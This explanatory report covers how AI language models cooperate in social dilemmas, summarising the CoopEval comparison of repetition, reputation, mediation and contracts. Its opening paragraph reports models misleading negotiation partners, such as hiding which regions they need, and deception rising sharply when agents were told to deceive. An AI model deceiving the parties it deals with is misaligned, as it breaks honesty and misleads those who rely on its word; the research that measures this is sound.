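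Judging by the models' private reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro also sent misleading messages more often than average, in 31.2 per cent of its negotiations compared with 20.2 per cent for the models overall. A player can keep every agreement and still mislead its partner, for example by hiding which regions it needs. When O'Neill and colleagues told agents to deceive where necessary, the share of negotiations with deception rose from 21.1 to 83.0 per cent, while the share of agreements kept fell only from 70.6 to 62.2 per cent. Counting broken promises would therefore have missed most of the added deception. The agents told to deceive won 32.7 per cent of their games.

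The game also lets players send troops to an opponent immediately, so a player can deliver its side of a bargain without the other having to trust its word. This protects only the recipient, because the sender still has to trust the recipient not to attack.

### Four ways to support cooperation

Binding rules can protect both sides. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four mechanisms that change a game so that selfish players have a reason to cooperate:

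| Mechanism | What it adds | What happens to a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Further rounds with the same partner | The partner can defect in later rounds |
| Reputation | A new partner each round, who sees a record of past moves | Later partners can defect |
| Mediation | A program that players may let choose for them | The program defects for the player who delegated |
| Contract | Payments that depend on the players' moves | It pays those who cooperated |

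Their theorem applies when a game has a Nash equilibrium, such as mutual defection, and another combination of moves that gives every player more, such as mutual cooperation. Each mechanism then has a subgame perfect equilibrium in which the players get the better payoffs, though for repetition and reputation the chance of another round must be high enough. Subgame perfect means that the strategies are still a Nash equilibrium from any point in the game onwards, so no player relies on a threat they would not carry out.

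For repetition, the proof uses grim trigger. For reputation, players label each other good or bad. A player becomes bad by failing to cooperate when all its current partners are good, and others defect against it from then on. Defecting against a bad player does not change one's own label. To apply this rule, a player must know why an earlier partner defected, so it also needs the records of that partner's partners. The full theorem therefore covers only Reputation+, the version of reputation that includes those records, and not Reputation−, which shows only a partner's own past games. In the experiments, repetition and both versions of reputation showed only the last three rounds. For short records, Tewolde and colleagues prove a weaker result, in which the threats need not be credible.

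A mediator can support cooperation in a single round if it cooperates for both players when both delegate to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player whose partner delegates gets 3 by delegating and 1 by defecting. If the partner doesn't delegate, the mediator defects, so delegating and defecting give the same payoff. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting, and neither player has to trust the other.

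The theorem does not rule out bad equilibria, such as one where all players defect and reject every contract. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether models find the cooperative outcome.

### A contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose two players with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 sign a contract under which a player who defects alone gives x points to the cooperator. The lone defector then gets 5 − x instead of 5, and the cooperator gets x instead of 0. If both make the same move, their payoffs don't change.

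If the partner cooperates, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 5 − x. Cooperating is better when 3 > 5 − x, so x must be more than 2. If the partner defects, cooperating earns x and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when x is more than 1. Any payment above 2 therefore makes cooperation the better move whatever the partner does. With a payment of 3, the game looks like this:

| With a payment of 3 | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
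|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Defect | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

A cooperator now gets 3 points whether the partner cooperates or defects, so it no longer needs to believe the partner's promises. The contract also works in a single round or a known last round, where grim trigger fails.

A payment that is too small can turn the game into Snowdrift. At 1.5, defecting is still better against a cooperator (3.5 points instead of 3), but cooperating is better against a defector (1.5 instead of 1). To make cooperating better whatever the other player does, the payment must exceed both T − R, the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and P − S, the loss from cooperating alone.

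In the Stag Hunt with the same four numbers, if a player who hunts hare alone has to pay its partner more than 1 point, hunting stag is the better choice whatever the partner does. With a payment of half a point, hunting stag is the better choice if the partner has more than a one-sixth chance of hunting stag too, compared with one-third when there is no payment.

Both players must accept the contract before it takes effect. They have good reason to, since each expects 3 points with it and 1 without it. Tewolde and colleagues cite a result by Jackson and Wilkie that letting each player commit to payments on its own does not achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

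### Which mechanisms worked best

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The prompts told the models to maximise their own points and used neutral labels for the moves. Every combination of models played each game three times. For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a design, the models voted, and only the winning design was offered.

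The experiments used the Prisoner's Dilemma (with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0) and three other social dilemmas. In the Public Goods game, three players each choose whether to contribute, with a multiplier of 1.5. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5, and the one with the lower price takes 2 points from the other, so each has an incentive to undercut the other slightly. In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest more with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

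Without a mechanism, the recent models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned before answering. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated often, about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in Public Goods. Newer models can still cooperate when they will play the same opponent again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in the first round of every one of Affonso's ten-round games.

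The table shows how far each mechanism moved average payoffs from universal defection (0) towards universal cooperation (100). The scores for individual games are calculated from the published averages. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods, they equal the percentage of cooperative moves.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
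| No mechanism | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7.2 |
| Reputation+ | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 22.7 |
| Reputation− | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32.1 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 58.7 |
| Mediation | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 69.5 |
| Contract | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80.1 |

Contracts had the best average, but their lead over repetition comes from two of the games. The lead is only 7 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and repetition did better in the Trust Game. The largest gap is in Public Goods, where a player who retaliates also hurts the other cooperator, while a contract can penalize only the defector.

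Weaker models lowered these averages. GPT-4o, for example, often failed to delegate to a good mediator. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which the models that earn more become more common. When cooperating earns a model more, this selection favours models that cooperate. After 1,000 steps, the populations with repetition, mediation or contracts all scored above 99, while the population without a mechanism scored 2.

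The models were mostly good at designing contracts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81 per cent of their proposals made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whichever move the other player made. But a binding contract can be a bad deal for one side. In Public Goods, Claude averaged 0.85 points with contracts, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have got if everyone had cooperated. Both models' scores varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too generous.

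The mechanisms ranked differently in the Stag Hunt, which was run as a check. Hunting stag together was worth 5 points. Models averaged 3.67 without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts, 4.79 with repetition and about 4.9 with either version of reputation. Contracts helped least, perhaps because they make a simple game more complicated for weaker models. Nobody gains by betraying a cooperator in the Stag Hunt, so a record of past moves may be enough.

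### Why changing partners weakened cooperation

Under the reputation mechanism, players meet a new partner in each round, and in the four dilemmas this worked much less well than repetition with the same partner. A player who defects against a stranger may never meet that stranger again, so any punishment has to come from others. They must read the record correctly and work out whether the defection was itself a punishment. Under reputation, the models mentioned uncertainty about other players in 58 per cent of their explanations, a much higher share than under the other mechanisms.

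The models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no record yet, and they defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against agents that had just defected. In such a population, a good record brings little benefit and a single defection can spread. Adding the history of a partner's partners, which theory requires for the strongest result, lowered the average score from 32.1 to 22.7.

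When Tewolde and colleagues raised the chance of another round in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 0.7 to 0.9, cooperation under Reputation− fell from about 54 to 32 per cent. A longer future should make a good reputation more valuable, so the models were probably not weighing future gains in the way the theorem assumes.

The effect of new partners varies by model. In some runs of the resource game, Yao and colleagues erased one agent's memory after each round. GPT-5 Mini and Qwen then reached the best joint result 6 to 8 percentage points less often, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better. Claude also used more of the available messages, so talk may have made up for the missing history.

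### What this implies for cheap talk

Tewolde and colleagues did not test free-form chat. Their agents could propose and vote on mediators and contracts but not discuss them, and under repetition and reputation the agents saw only past moves. The paper's appendix lists cheap talk among the devices that cannot resolve a social dilemma, but this argument applies only to players who maximise points in a single round. When the game repeats, talk could still help players settle on cooperation.

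Even with repeated play, 23 per cent of moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma were defections, so there was still room for that kind of help. Chat might help even more when partners change, because an agent could explain to a new partner that an earlier defection was a punishment. But a habitual exploiter could offer the same excuse, so the new partner would have to check it against the record of earlier moves.

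The failures in the richer games suggest that enforcement would solve only part of the problem. A payment removes the temptation to break an agreement, but an agent that forgets its own proposal might still break a contract and then owe the payment. A contract also doesn't help parties who never agree on one, like the voters who rejected acceptable deals. Repeating the agreed terms in the prompt just before the final decision, or telling agents when their vote is likely to be decisive, may be more useful for those failures.

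The success of contracts also cannot be attributed to the payments alone, because the models first proposed terms, voted and accepted them. Experimenters could separate the effect of agreeing from the effect of the payments by running the same proposals and votes in games where nobody collects the payments, which would make the contract cheap talk. Any rise in cooperation over silent games would show how far models keep an agreement without enforcement, and the difference between these games and the binding version would be the effect of the payments.
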